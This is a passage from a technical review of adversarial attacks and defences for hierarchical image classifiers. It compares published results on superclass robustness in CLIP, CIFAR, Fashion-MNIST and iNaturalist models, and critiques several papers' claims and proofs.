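| Original CLIP | 64.90% | 7.21% | 2.69% |
| TeCoA | 52.62% | 38.91% | 37.62% |
| PMG-FT | 57.36% | 39.72% | 38.09% |
| FARE | 59.67% | 37.93% | 37.18% |
| AoS | 61.70% | 43.88% | 42.18% |
| Hyperbolic, one tree | 62.14% | 44.34% | 42.72% |
| Hyperbolic, five trees | 62.49% | 45.39% | 43.85% |

The hyperbolic model improves on the three older defences by about 5 points under AutoAttack, but its lead over AoS is only 0.5 points with one tree and 1.7 with five. It trains faster than AoS, taking 73 minutes per pass through the data instead of 131. Using ten trees instead of five brought no further gain under AutoAttack. The superclass tests leave out AoS, so they don't show whether the strongest earlier defence has the weakness that motivated the hyperbolic model.

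The advantage at the small budget of 1/255 shrinks when the attacker may change the image more. At 4/255, the one-tree model classified 9.92% of images correctly under PGD, and TeCoA classified 8.38%. Training with the larger budget raised the hyperbolic model's accuracy under PGD to 19.04% but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images to 38.75%.

### Where the superclass gains come from

The defence scored almost 10 points higher than TeCoA both before superclass attacks (71.68% against 61.80%) and under them (57.13% against 47.20%). It made the model better at recognising superclasses, but the attacks still lowered both models' scores by about 14.6 points.

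Most of the improvement also came just from including superclasses in the training. The simple Euclidean version reached 55.38%, achieving roughly four fifths of the gain over TeCoA. A carefully tuned Euclidean version reached 56.04%, about a point below the main hyperbolic model and slightly above the 55.93% of a hyperbolic model with a different limit on how close vectors may come to the edge of the ball. The geometry mattered more for labels, where the main model scored 42.72% and the best Euclidean one scored 39.90%.

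Dong and colleagues explain the benefit of hyperbolic space by the size of the margin, the gap between the correct class and its nearest rival. They show that the margin can grow without limit as vectors approach the edge of the ball. But this requires the picture's vector to point in exactly the same direction as the correct text. If the angles to the correct text and the rival are $\theta$ and $\theta'$, the margin instead approaches

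$$\ln\frac{1 - \cos\theta'}{1 - \cos\theta}$$

up to a constant factor. With cosines of 0.9 for the correct text and 0 for the rival, the limit is about 2.3. A larger margin among the vectors also protects against pixel changes only if the image encoder doesn't move the vectors correspondingly further.

When Dong and colleagues gave 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels random superclasses, label accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 44.59% to 43.10%, still well above TeCoA's 39.07%. The method therefore tolerates mistakes in the tree, which is useful when a language model has written it, but much of the gain in label robustness doesn't depend on every label having a sensible superclass. Superclass robustness could be more sensitive to these mistakes, because a wrong tree changes which answers count as correct.

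## Whether a superclass is harder to fool than a label

According to the 2022 paper that introduced the convex attack on bottom-up classifiers, hierarchical classifiers are inherently more robust than ordinary ones because changing the superclass generally takes a larger perturbation than changing the label. If this is right, anyone could make an existing classifier safer by adding a superclass map, without retraining.

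### The argument and its premises

The argument has four premises:

1. The smallest perturbation that changes the superclass is at least as large as the smallest one that changes the label.
2. On real networks, it is usually clearly larger.
3. People notice larger perturbations more easily.
4. A classifier is more robust if an attacker has to make a more noticeable change to fool it.

The first premise, that changing the superclass takes at least as large a perturbation as changing the label, has been proved for every bottom-up classifier. The two perturbations can still be the same size, so the second premise has to come from measurements. For the third, the researchers used the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical pictures and lower for pictures that look less alike. Fashion-MNIST pictures altered to change the superclass scored lower than those altered by a flat attack.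 But the superclass attack also used a large safety margin, which made many of its changes bigger than necessary.

The conclusion doesn't follow from these premises, because the first premise compares two attack goals against one network, while the conclusion compares two classifiers. Adding a superclass map to a network changes only which errors count and leaves every score as it was. Perturbations that made the network label a Persian cat as a Siamese or a sedan still do so.

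A classifier isn't necessarily more robust because fewer of its mistakes count as errors. If all the labels were in one superclass, no perturbation could change the predicted superclass, but the prediction would be useless. A fair test would compare two different networks on the same task, such as deciding whether a picture shows an animal or a vehicle. The experiments with convex attacks come closer to such a test. In them, top-down classifiers were weaker than bottom-up ones, which suggests that a hierarchical design can even make a classifier easier to fool.

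The premises support the narrower claim that a network's superclass predictions are at least as robust to attack as its label predictions. This matters for a system that needs only the superclass, but its practical value depends on how much more robust the superclass predictions are.

### How much protection the larger perturbation gives

On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, Alkhouri and colleagues needed an average $\ell_2$ perturbation of 0.149 to change the label and 0.2164, or 45% more, to change the superclass under a sensible grouping. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the change is even across all 3,072 of them, these perturbations shift each value by about 0.7 and 1 steps out of 255, respectively, which a person would be unlikely to see.

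The comparison is more direct when both attacks have the same budget. At 8/255, Ma and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network gave the right label for 21.36% of pictures under a flat attack, and the right superclass for 24.60% under the worst-case superclass attack. The superclass was right on only about three more pictures in every hundred, and the sampling error is about half that difference.

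Dong and colleagues measured a somewhat larger difference in 2026, when they ran AutoAttack with a budget of 1/255 on CLIP models trained to resist attacks. The table shows the share of each model's correct answers that remained correct under attack, calculated by dividing its accuracy under attack by its accuracy on unaltered pictures.

| Model | Correct labels that survived | Correct superclasses that survived |
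|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, trained on label attacks | 71% | 76% |
| Euclidean, trained with superclasses | 72% | 81% |
| Hyperbolic, trained with superclasses | 69% | 80% |

The gap is 5 points for the model that never trained on superclasses and 9 to 11 points for the others, so much of the advantage seems to come from training. Because these models score superclasses from separate prompts, fooling the superclass doesn't necessarily require fooling the label, so their superclass answers could have been easier to fool.

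### How often flat attacks stay inside the superclass

Suppose a flat attack always finds the nearest wrong label. If that label is in the true superclass, the attacker needs a larger perturbation to change the superclass. If it is outside, the same perturbation changes both the label and the superclass, so the grouping gives that picture no extra protection. The share of flat attacks that stay inside the true superclass is therefore a rough estimate of the share of pictures that benefit from the grouping.

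Ma and colleagues counted how many of the pictures with a wrong label still had the right superclass. They tested a standard network and two robust ones. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises the network when its output changes under attack.

| Dataset and pictures | Standard training | Adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unaltered | 84.46% | 83.75% | 77.39% |
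| CIFAR-10, PGD | 80.00% | 75.56% | 77.14% |
| CIFAR-100, unaltered | 33.71% | 35.57% | 34.84% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 36.80% | 39.06% | 38.22% |

They compare these rates with the chance of picking the right superclass at random, which is 50% for CIFAR-10 and 5% for CIFAR-100. A more precise baseline is a random wrong label, which falls in the right superclass about 47% and 4% of the time. On the standard networks, PGD errors stayed in the right superclass 1.7 times as often as random wrong labels would on CIFAR-10, and nine times as often on CIFAR-100. Most CIFAR-100 errors still fell outside the right superclass, because each picture has only four wrong labels in its own superclass and 95 outside it.

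When the network got a label wrong, it was about as likely to get the superclass wrong with an attack as without one. Ma and colleagues infer that pictures altered by flat PGD degrade superclass accuracy no more than unaltered ones do. That is true per label error, but the attack causes many more of these errors. On the standard CIFAR-100 network, it raised the share of pictures put in the wrong superclass from about 17% to 75%.

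The CIFAR-100 figures may also be too high. After the flat attack, the standard network labelled only 0.01% of pictures correctly, so the share of errors that kept the superclass should almost equal the superclass accuracy. Ma and colleagues report 36.80% for the first but 24.89% for the second, which comes from another experiment and may involve a separately trained network. Both figures are far above chance.

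Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) report results for larger groups of labels in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*. They used one network to alter 19,025 ImageNet pictures that seven networks had all classified correctly, then recorded how the other networks classified the altered pictures. This produced 289,244 successful transfers. In 71% of them, the wrong label was already among the five most probable for the original picture.

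| Group | Labels in the group | Errors that stayed in the group | Rate for a random wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Primates | 20 | 56.8% | 1.9% |
| Hoofed mammals | 17 | 44.3% | 1.6% |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |

More errors stay within large groups partly because those groups contain more wrong labels. Relative to chance, felines are the most tightly clustered group in the table, although almost half of their errors fell outside the group. The attacks could also stop once a picture fooled a network, which favours labels close to the original. Attacks that used their full budget (38/255 for PGD) might have produced labels outside these groups more often.

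On the biological tree of iNaturalist-H, flat attacks likewise caused errors about as severe as those the networks made without an attack. *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity* reports the average distance between the true and predicted species for networks trained at several budgets. For the network trained at 6/255, it was 3.44 both before and after the attack, and for the one trained at 8/255, it was 3.76 before and 3.71 after. Training with larger budgets also made errors on unaltered pictures more severe, raising the average distance from 3.21 at 4/255 to 3.76 at 8/255.

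### Why errors stay among similar labels

The clustering follows visual similarity, which superclasses only partly capture. In *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) trained robust networks on six datasets and recorded which labels PGD changed to which others. The confusions were roughly symmetric, with cats often classified as dogs and dogs as cats, but dogs were almost never classified as trucks. On a set of house-number photographs, the attacked networks often confused 6 with 8, which have similar shapes.

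A label can be easy to change even when its superclass is hard to change. Under PGD, one of Tian and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks still labeled an average of 43% of animal pictures and 66% of vehicle pictures correctly. Cats had the lowest rate, at 25.3%. Many of the wrong answers for animals were other animals, so these figures are weak evidence of how easily an attacker could turn an animal into a vehicle. Tian and colleagues also found that changing a picture's background could make the weakest label more robust, so labels may be similar partly because their objects appear in similar settings.

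*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) reports the same pattern in a robust CIFAR-10 network. Cats were closer to dogs, birds and deer than to automobiles and trucks, and under a 20-step PGD attack the network more often confused labels with similar meanings. The paper treats these confusions as a measure of distance, because an untargeted attack should find the most vulnerable wrong label. This is only approximately true. PGD lowers the true label's probability without comparing the distances to the other labels, so it can miss the nearest one.

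Features shared between labels plausibly make a superclass harder to fool than a label. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) used heatmaps to show that a network relied on similar regions, such as wheels, to recognise automobiles and trucks. Wheels are therefore evidence for either label over any animal. An attacker who wants an automobile classified as "truck" can leave the wheels alone and alter the features that separate trucks from automobiles, but one who wants "cat" also has to overcome the evidence from the wheels.

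Networks may lose some of this protection during training. The same paper found that networks used fewer shared features at the end of training than at their most robust point, though the difference wasn't significant when the perturbation budget in training was small (2/255). The paper didn't measure superclass robustness, so the link to superclass attacks is still a hypothesis.

Targeted attacks reach distant labels less often than similar ones, but they still often succeed. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* tested five targeted attacks on three undefended ImageNet networks. For each label, it used the most and least similar targets according to four sources of similarity, including WordNet and CLIP. The average success rate was 46% to 56% for the most similar targets and 39% to 44% for the least similar ones. These averages include a one-step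 attack and one that estimates gradients from random changes, so stronger attacks would probably succeed more often on both kinds of target. A superclass attacker can also try several labels, while these attacks had only one.

### Measuring the cost between superclasses

Alkhouri and colleagues turned these comparisons into measures for a whole network. Let $D_m$ be the set of pictures that the network gives label $m$. The standard measure $g(m)$ is the average size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label of a picture in $D_m$. The coarse measure $c(m; T)$ is the average size of the smallest one that moves the picture out of its superclass:

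$$c(m;T) = \frac{1}{|D_m|}\sum_{x \in D_m} d_{\text{leave}}(x)$$

Averaging each measure over all labels gives the 0.149 and 0.2164 above.

The average costs of moving between superclasses form a matrix $C$, where $G(m,n)$ is the average cost of turning label $m$ into label $n$:

$$C(i,j) = \frac{1}{|S_i|\,|S_j|}\sum_{m \in S_i}\sum_{n \in S_j} G(m,n)$$

The entry in the "cat" row and the "vehicle" column directly measures how hard it is to make the classifier label a cat image as a vehicle, which no untargeted measure does. Because the entry is an average, it overstates the difficulty for an attacker who can choose the label, but comparing entries can still show which superclasses are relatively close.

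The next table gives the averages for standard networks. Some groupings are sensible, and others just follow the dataset's label order.

| Dataset and grouping | Change the label | Leave the superclass | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: animals; airplane and ship; automobile and truck | 0.149 | 0.2164 | 45% |
| CIFAR-10: three groups in list order | 0.149 | 0.171 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10: four groups, including cat with dog | 0.149 | 0.182 | 22% |
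| CIFAR-10: four groups in list order | 0.149 | 0.168 | 13% |
| Fashion-MNIST: tops and bags; shoes; trousers and dresses | 0.399 | 0.588 | 47% |
| Fashion-MNIST: three groups in list order | 0.399 | 0.424 | 6% |
| Fashion-MNIST: four groups, including all shoes together | 0.399 | 0.467 | 17% |
| Fashion-MNIST: four groups in list order | 0.399 | 0.421 | 6% |

Even arbitrary groupings make a superclass harder to fool than a label, because some of the nearest wrong labels fall in the true superclass by chance. The sensible three-way groupings do much better, but they also benefit from having larger superclasses. In CIFAR-10, the largest superclass has six labels in the sensible grouping and four in the arbitrary one. The more labels a superclass has, the more ways an image can be mislabeled without leaving it.

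The four-way groupings are a fairer test because their sensible and arbitrary versions have superclasses of the same sizes. The sensible grouping made attacks only about 8% harder on CIFAR-10 and 11% harder on Fashion-MNIST than the arbitrary one did. Neither sensible grouping is ideal; the CIFAR-10 one, for example, puts airplanes with birds. A better control for the 45% increase would shuffle the labels at random among superclasses of six, two and two.

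All these perturbation sizes are upper limits, because they come from PGD towards individual labels, and the later direct attack by Alkhouri and colleagues found smaller perturbations. The perturbation needed to leave a superclass may therefore be closer in size to the one needed to change a label than the table indicates.

### Searching for the best grouping

If the costs depend on the grouping, one can look for a grouping that makes superclasses hard to confuse. Alkhouri and colleagues score each ordered pair of superclasses by how much harder it is to move between them than to change labels inside the first one:

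$$\Pi(i,j) = C(i,j) - C(i,i)$$

The best grouping has the largest sum of all these differences, $\alpha$, provided that every difference between two distinct superclasses is positive. Ten labels can form three superclasses in 9,330 ways, four in 34,105 and five in 42,525.

A local search avoids trying every grouping of labels into superclasses. It finds the pair of superclasses with the smallest $\Pi(i,j)$ and moves one label from $i$ to $j$, choosing the label that is easiest to turn into one in $j$. If it reaches a grouping it has already visited, it restarts from a random one. On CIFAR-10, the search found the same best groupings as the exhaustive method after an average of 2,000 to 2,400 steps.

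With three superclasses, the best CIFAR-10 grouping put automobiles with trucks and dogs with horses. The remaining six labels, including ship and cat, formed the third superclass. Its differences from the other two added up to only 0.032, compared with 0.38 for automobiles and trucks. With four superclasses, the search separated ships and airplanes from cats, birds, deer and frogs. The third superclass therefore looks more like a group of leftovers than evidence that networks confuse ships with cats. On Fashion-MNIST with four superclasses, however, coats shared a superclass with bags. Alkhouri and colleagues note that a small perturbation can be enough to confuse two labels that aren't close in meaning.

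The score $\alpha$ can't show how many superclasses to use, because it is a sum of differences and adding superclasses adds more of them. For CIFAR-10, $\alpha$ rises from 0.59 with three superclasses to 1.17 with four and 1.645 with five, while the number of differences rises from 6 to 12 to 20. The average difference is about 0.10 with three or four superclasses and 0.08 with five.

The formula for $C(i,i)$ also has a problem. Taken literally, it includes the zero cost of turning each label into itself, which halves the average for a superclass of two labels and makes it zero for a single label. This would favour small superclasses, even though a single-label superclass gives no more protection than the label itself. The best CIFAR-10 groupings contain no single-label superclasses, so Alkhouri and colleagues may have left out the zeros in practice.

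A grouping that is hard to attack may be useless. Putting cats and ships in one superclass could hide an error that matters to the user. The choice of superclasses should depend first on which mistakes are harmful, and a robustness score can then help choose between equally acceptable groupings.

### Four groupings of the same clothes

In the 2022 work that introduced the convex attack, researchers tested the effect of grouping on a single Fashion-MNIST network. They based one grouping on where people wear each item. For the others, they plotted the images as points using t-SNE, principal component analysis (PCA) and UMAP, which place similar images close together, and then grouped the labels by eye.

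| Basis | Superclasses, separated by semicolons | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| Position on the body | T-shirt, pullover, coat, shirt; trousers; dress; sandal, sneaker, boot; bag | 10 |
| t-SNE | T-shirt, dress; trousers; pullover, coat, shirt; sandal, sneaker, boot; bag | 15 |
| PCA | T-shirt; trousers, dress; pullover, coat, shirt; sandal, sneaker; bag, boot | 17 |
| UMAP | T-shirt, pullover, coat; trousers; dress, sandal, shirt, sneaker, boot; bag | 10 |

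The last column gives the margin, in logits, that the attack needed to remove about 90% of the superclass accuracy. At that level of success, the perturbations were larger for the t-SNE and PCA groupings than for the other two. The researchers suggest designing groupings that force attackers to make more visible changes.

Yet the ordering of the measured perturbations is unlikely to match that of the smallest perturbations needed. If one superclass lies entirely inside another, leaving the smaller one can't require a larger perturbation. For T-shirts, pullovers, coats, shirts, sandals and sneakers, the PCA superclass lies inside the body-position superclass, so leaving it requires no larger a perturbation. The same is true of the t-SNE superclasses for eight labels, and only T-shirts and dresses could be exceptions.

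The safety margin, which pushes pictures past the boundary, is a more likely explanation because it was largest for t-SNE and PCA. The experiment does show that how well this particular attack performs depends on the grouping. Comparing the groupings themselves would require finding the smallest successful perturbation for each picture, and using more than the 100 pictures behind the averages at a fixed perturbation size.

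### Whether fewer classes are safer

Theory also gives a reason to expect superclasses to be harder to fool. In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) prove a limit on robustness that becomes stricter as the number of classes grows. They assume that a generator turns a list of normally distributed random numbers into a picture, and that small changes in the numbers cause only small changes in the picture.

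A classifier divides the space of these numbers into one region per class. Let $\rho$ be a distance in that space. For $K$ equally common classes, the share of pictures that lie within $\rho$ of another class is at least

$$1 - K\Big[1 - \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/K) + \rho\big)\Big]$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal number is below $t$. The smoothness of the generator converts $\rho$ into a limit on the change to the picture. With $\rho = 0.5$, the formula gives the following minimum shares:

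| Number of classes | Share of pictures that must be within 0.5 of another class |
|---|---|
| 2 | 38% |
| 10 | 63% |
| 20 | 68% |
| 100 | 76% |

With more classes, each class's region is smaller, so more pictures lie near a boundary. Replacing the 100 labels of CIFAR-100 with its 20 superclasses modestly lowers the minimum, from 76% to 68%. Replacing the ten classes of CIFAR-10 with two superclasses has a larger effect, though the two aren't equally common.

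The theorem covers any classifier, including one trained only on superclasses, so it avoids the mistake of comparing two attack goals on a single network. But it limits only the best robustness any classifier could achieve, and a real superclass network can fall far short of that limit and be easier to fool than a good label network. Fawzi and colleagues also note that an earlier bound showed the opposite trend, with the probability of fooling the classifier falling as the number of classes grew.

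The limit applies to changing the class to any other, so it doesn't cover an attacker who wants one particular superclass. Dividing the other labels into more superclasses can make the true superclass easier to leave without making the chosen one easier to reach. Having more labels inside the chosen superclass helps the targeted attacker, because adding a label there can reduce the perturbation needed to enter it and never increases it.

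## Defences that use the hierarchy

Ordinary adversarial training already makes superclass predictions more robust. It raised the superclass accuracy of Ma and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network under the worst-case superclass attack from 0% to 24.60%. But this training does not use the hierarchy, so a defender who cares mostly about superclasses may be able to do better.

### Why flat adversarial training may fall short

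A network learns to resist the kind of attack it is trained on. If flat attacks mostly change predictions from Persian cat to Siamese cat, training strengthens the boundary between those two labels but does little for the boundary between cats and vehicles. Dong and colleagues offer this explanation for the poor superclass accuracy of CLIP models trained on label attacks, and their defence trains the model on attacks at every level of the tree.

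How often adversarial training includes attacks that cross a superclass boundary depends on the dataset. When flat PGD fooled Ma and colleagues' adversarially trained networks, about 76% of the errors stayed in the right superclass on CIFAR-10, but only 39% did on CIFAR-100. Most of the successful training attacks on CIFAR-100 therefore probably crossed a superclass boundary, so a shortage of such attacks can't be the main problem there.

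One of the baselines in the same work tests the explanation more directly. It is a CIFAR-100 network trained on pictures pushed for ten steps towards random labels outside their superclass. Under the worst-case attack at 8/255, it did worse than the network with ordinary adversarial training, even though the extra training should have helped. Ma and colleagues found the same with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, where it kept 39.2% of pictures in the right superclass and the network with ordinary adversarial training kept 43.6%.

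This doesn't settle the matter, because a random label is usually far from the true one. A ten-step attack that pushes a picture from "tiger" towards "skyscraper" will often fail, and the network then trains on a picture that was never close to being misclassified. Its higher accuracy on unaltered pictures (64.74% against 58.62%) is what one would expect from training on weaker attacks. A better test would push each training picture towards the nearest label outside its superclass.

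Another baseline changed the loss. It added a superclass term to the usual cross-entropy, where $q_a$ is the total probability of the labels in the true superclass:

$$\ell = -\ln p_y - \ln q_a$$

The training attacks used this loss too. The table shows superclass accuracy on CIFAR-10 for two small networks with a budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Ordinary loss | Added superclass term |
|---|---|---|
| Flat attack | 84.11% | 87.4% |
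| PGD on the loss with the superclass term | 77.97% | 81.12% |
| Worst-case superclass attack | 77.44% | 22.34% |

The new loss looks better under the first two attacks but very poor under the third. A gap of almost 60 points between white-box attacks with the same budget suggests gradient masking. The network may have learned to make its training loss hard for an attack to increase, without moving the decision boundary any further from the images.

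### The HAR network

Ma and colleagues' main proposal is the hierarchical adversarially robust (HAR) network, which uses the multiplication rule to combine one superclass network with a separate label network for each superclass.

The superclass network trains on all the pictures, but learns to predict only their superclasses. Each label network trains only on pictures from its own superclass, such as fish. All the networks use the same kind of adversarial training, either PGD or TRADES, and they can train in parallel because none depends on another. This is meant to make the superclass network robust to attacks that change the superclass, and each label network robust to attacks that change a label to a similar one.

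Each network is a ResNet10 with 4.9 million weights. CIFAR-100 needs 21 of them, or about 103 million weights, which is four times as many as in the single ResNet50 used for comparison. For CIFAR-10, three ResNet10s have 14.7 million weights, fewer than the 21.3 million in the single ResNet34. Ma and colleagues state that the single network is also larger on their 25-label subset of CIFAR-100, but a ResNet50 has 25.6 million weights and six ResNet10s have 29.4 million. So only the CIFAR-10 test rules out extra weights as the reason for a gain.

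In each cell of the next table, the first figure is for the single network and the second for HAR. The budget is 8/255, and the CIFAR-100 attacks take 20 steps.

| Dataset and training | Labels, unaltered | Superclasses, unaltered | Superclasses, flat attack | Superclasses, worst-case attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 84.31% / 79.80% | 97.49% / 95.57% | 87.40% / 86.38% | 72.00% / 79.52% |
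| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 79.70% / 77.78% | 95.69% / 94.49% | 88.15% / 86.07% | 79.76% / 81.23% |
| 25 labels, PGD | 61.96% / 57.48% | 86.08% / 89.16% | 70.68% / 63.32% | 42.20% / 52.32% |
| 25 labels, TRADES | 59.28% / 55.44% | 84.16% / 84.96% | 69.60% / 66.36% | 48.04% / 58.96% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 58.62% / 48.53% | 69.81% / 66.23% | 37.80% / 30.53% | 24.60% / 25.80% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 57.12% / 46.62% | 67.67% / 62.49% | 41.47% / 32.86% | 30.00% / 29.20% |

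HAR does worse under the flat attack in every row, but better under the worst-case attack in every row except the last. On the 25-label subset, it gains more than 10 points under the worst-case attack, though with a slightly larger system.

On the full CIFAR-100, the gain nearly disappears. After 200 steps, HAR led by 0.4 points with PGD training and 0.1 with TRADES, or four pictures and one picture out of the 1,000 tested. Differences this small could easily be chance, though Ma and colleagues call the improvement significant. HAR also lost about 10 points of label accuracy on unaltered pictures, probably in part because each label network learned from only a twentieth of the training pictures.

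The CIFAR-10 result is the most relevant to targeted superclass attacks because the dataset has only two superclasses, so each successful attack moved an animal to "vehicle" or a vehicle to "animal". With PGD training, HAR raised the accuracy under attack by 7.5 points. However, a single network trained with TRADES instead of PGD did just as well as HAR's split network with PGD, at 79.76% against 79.52%, and had almost the same label accuracy.

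### Attacking only the superclass network

The attacks in the table use the gradients of the whole HAR system, so the attacker knows about the defence. The attacker could also ignore the label networks and push the superclass network towards each wrong superclass in turn. The next table shows the accuracy on CIFAR-100 after each attack.

| Training | Superclass network only, 20 steps | Whole system, 20 steps | Whole system, 200 steps |
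|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.00% | 4.00% | 3.30% |
| PGD | 29.96% | 25.80% | 24.40% |
| TRADES | 29.38% | 29.20% | 28.90% |

Attacking the superclass network alone was weaker than attacking the whole system, for both adversarially trained systems. However, Ma and colleagues ran the superclass-only attack for 20 steps and the whole-system attack for 200. At 20 steps each, the difference is still 4 points with PGD training but only 0.2 points with TRADES.

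The whole system gives an attacker more options because of the multiplication rule. HAR can classify an image as a vehicle even while the superclass network still favours "cat", so an attacker can also gain by making the cat network less confident and the vehicle network more confident.

On the undefended system the order is reversed. The attack on the superclass network fooled the system on every picture, while the attack on the whole system, which looks stronger, failed on 3.3% of them even after 200 steps. The whole-system attack therefore misses some perturbations that exist, which weakens the other results. A fair test of HAR would run both attacks on every picture and count a success for either one, which could also lower the measured accuracy of the trained systems.

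### Training from the top of the tree down

*A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity* (Jeanneret et al.) trains a single network with a curriculum that follows the iNaturalist-H tree. The network first learns to distinguish the broadest groups, then moves down one level at a time until it reaches the species.

Each move down the tree needs a larger output layer. The new layer starts by copying the parent's weights $W$ and bias $b$ to each of its children. If node $i$ is a child of node $j$, then

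$$W_i^{\text{new}} = W_j^{\text{old}}, \qquad b_i^{\text{new}} = b_j^{\text{old}}$$

All the children of a node therefore begin with identical scores, and further training separates them. The network trains for 200,000 steps and moves down a level after 2%, 4%, 6%, 15%, 25% and 35% of them, which leaves the last 65% for species. Every stage uses free adversarial training, a fast method that updates both the picture and the network from the same gradient computation, several times per batch.

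Jeanneret and colleagues report that the curriculum raised label accuracy under attack by 1.85 points and lowered the average mistake by 0.17 levels, on average. Their results for the three hierarchical attacks are slightly different:

| Attack | Gain in label accuracy | Reduction in average mistake |
|---|---|---|
| LHA, towards nearby labels | 1.45 points | 0.18 |
| GHA, towards distant labels | 1.72 points | 0.16 |
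| NHA, against whole nodes | 1.91 points | 0.16 |

The mean of these three gains is 1.69 points, so the headline figure must use a different average.

Much of the curriculum's benefit is better recognition in general. The table compares the best networks with and without the curriculum under 50 steps of ordinary PGD. Each cell lists the standard network first.

| Budget | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked | Points lost to the attack |
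|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 31.40% / 32.84% | 12.33% / 13.36% | 19.07 / 19.48 |
| 6/255 | 24.87% / 27.19% | 7.13% / 8.32% | 17.74 / 18.87 |
| 8/255 | 19.65% / 23.29% | 4.31% / 6.07% | 15.34 / 17.22 |

At every budget, the attack lowered the curriculum network's accuracy by slightly more points than the standard network's, but the curriculum network remained more accurate because it started higher. Its mistakes were also milder even before any attack. For the 4/255 networks, the average severity of mistakes on unaltered pictures was 3.04 with the curriculum and 3.21 without it. Under PGD, the averages were 3.06 and 3.20.

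These networks also had different training settings, because Jeanneret and colleagues tuned the settings for each method. With equal settings, accuracy under PGD was 11.07% without the curriculum, 11.90% with a curriculum that started each new layer from scratch, and 12.15% with copied weights, so most of the gain came from learning broad groups first. Evenly spaced stages left too little training for species and lowered the accuracy to 10.52%.

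The defence only affects training, so a white-box attack on the trained network already uses all the information an informed attacker would need. But none of the attacks targeted a superclass chosen in advance. The accuracies are also for species, so the gain in superclass accuracy is unknown.

### Adding superclass outputs

Alkhouri and colleagues train one network to predict both the label and the superclass, with an output for each label and each superclass. During training, the correct label and the correct superclass each get a target of 0.5, and all other outputs get 0. For CIFAR-10 with three superclasses, the superclass outputs add only 384 weights to a network of 1.2 million.

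They then measured the average size of the smallest perturbation found that changes the superclass, using targeted PGD under the $\ell_2$ norm.

| Dataset and grouping | Ordinary network | With superclass outputs | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, three sensible groups | 0.2164 | 0.396 | 83% |
| CIFAR-10, three groups in list order | 0.171 | 0.241 | 41% |
| CIFAR-10, four sensible groups | 0.182 | 0.244 | 34% |
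| CIFAR-10, four groups in list order | 0.168 | 0.22 | 31% |
| Fashion-MNIST, three sensible groups | 0.588 | 1.369 | 133% |
| Fashion-MNIST, three groups in list order | 0.424 | 0.71 | 67% |
| Fashion-MNIST, four sensible groups | 0.467 | 0.545 | 17% |
| Fashion-MNIST, four groups in list order | 0.421 | 0.443 | 5% |

The two columns measure different tasks. To fool the ordinary network, the attacker only has to make a label outside the true superclass score highest. To fool the new network, the attacker also has to make the superclass output wrong. Fooling both outputs always takes at least as large a perturbation as fooling just one.

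For example, suppose the label output becomes wrong when one pixel value changes by 0.2, and the superclass output becomes wrong when a different pixel value changes by 0.2. Fooling both takes an $\ell_2$ perturbation of 0.28, which is 41% larger than the perturbation needed to fool one, even though neither output has become harder to fool.

Alkhouri and colleagues also present a theorem that their training never lowers the average cost of changing the superclass. Let $f$ be the scores of the ordinary network and $k$ those of the new one. For a target label $t$, the proof compares two sets of conditions:

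$$\text{Ordinary:}\quad f_t(x+\delta) > f_i(x+\delta) \ \text{ for every label } i \ne t$$

$$\text{New:}\quad k_t(x+\delta) > k_i(x+\delta) \ \text{ for every label } i \ne t, \text{ and the output for } T(t) \text{ beats every other superclass output}$$

According to the proof, the second set has more conditions, so fewer perturbations satisfy it and the smallest one must be at least as large. This would follow if $k$ and $f$ gave the labels the same scores. But the two networks have different weights and training targets, so a perturbation that satisfies the second set may not satisfy the first.

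A counterexample needs only one pixel value $x$, starting at 0. In the ordinary network, let "cat" score 0 and "sedan" score $x - 2$, so the attacker has to raise $x$ to 2. In the new network, let "cat" score 0 and "sedan" score $2x - 2$, and let the two superclass outputs have the same scores. The predicted label and superclass then both change at $x = 1$. The attacker has to change two predictions instead of one, but can do so with a smaller change to $x$. The proof doesn't rule out such a pair of networks. It shows that, within one network, fooling both outputs takes at least as large a change to the input as fooling the label output alone.

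The measurements still suggest that the training has some effect. The perturbation needed to change just the label, which involves one output in both networks, grew on CIFAR-10 from 0.149 to between 0.192 and 0.207. On Fashion-MNIST it went from 0.399 to between 0.385 and 0.467, so the benefit there is less clear. One could test how much of the rise from 0.2164 to 0.396 is genuine by ignoring the superclass outputs and looking up the superclass of the top label in both networks.

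The attack accounts for the defence by targeting both outputs, but any wrong superclass counts as a success. The networks also had no adversarial training. Even the improved CIFAR-10 figure of 0.396 is below the $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 that Ma and colleagues allow for images of the same size.

### Checking that labels and parents agree

Requiring the attacker to fool both outputs would be fair if the system rejected every picture on which the two disagreed. *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* (2022) studies this kind of check in classifiers that decide separately whether each label applies. If such a classifier detects a "vehicle" but none of the kinds of vehicle it knows, someone may have tampered with the picture.

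The paper builds its trees from WordNet, with 35 labels for PASCAL-VOC and 116 for NUS-WIDE. It states two rules for a consistent answer. A parent that is on must have at least one child that is on, and a parent whose children are all off must be off too. These rules are logically equivalent. Neither covers a child that is on while its parent is off, although the paper gives "bicycle" without "wheeled vehicle" as an example of a suspicious answer.

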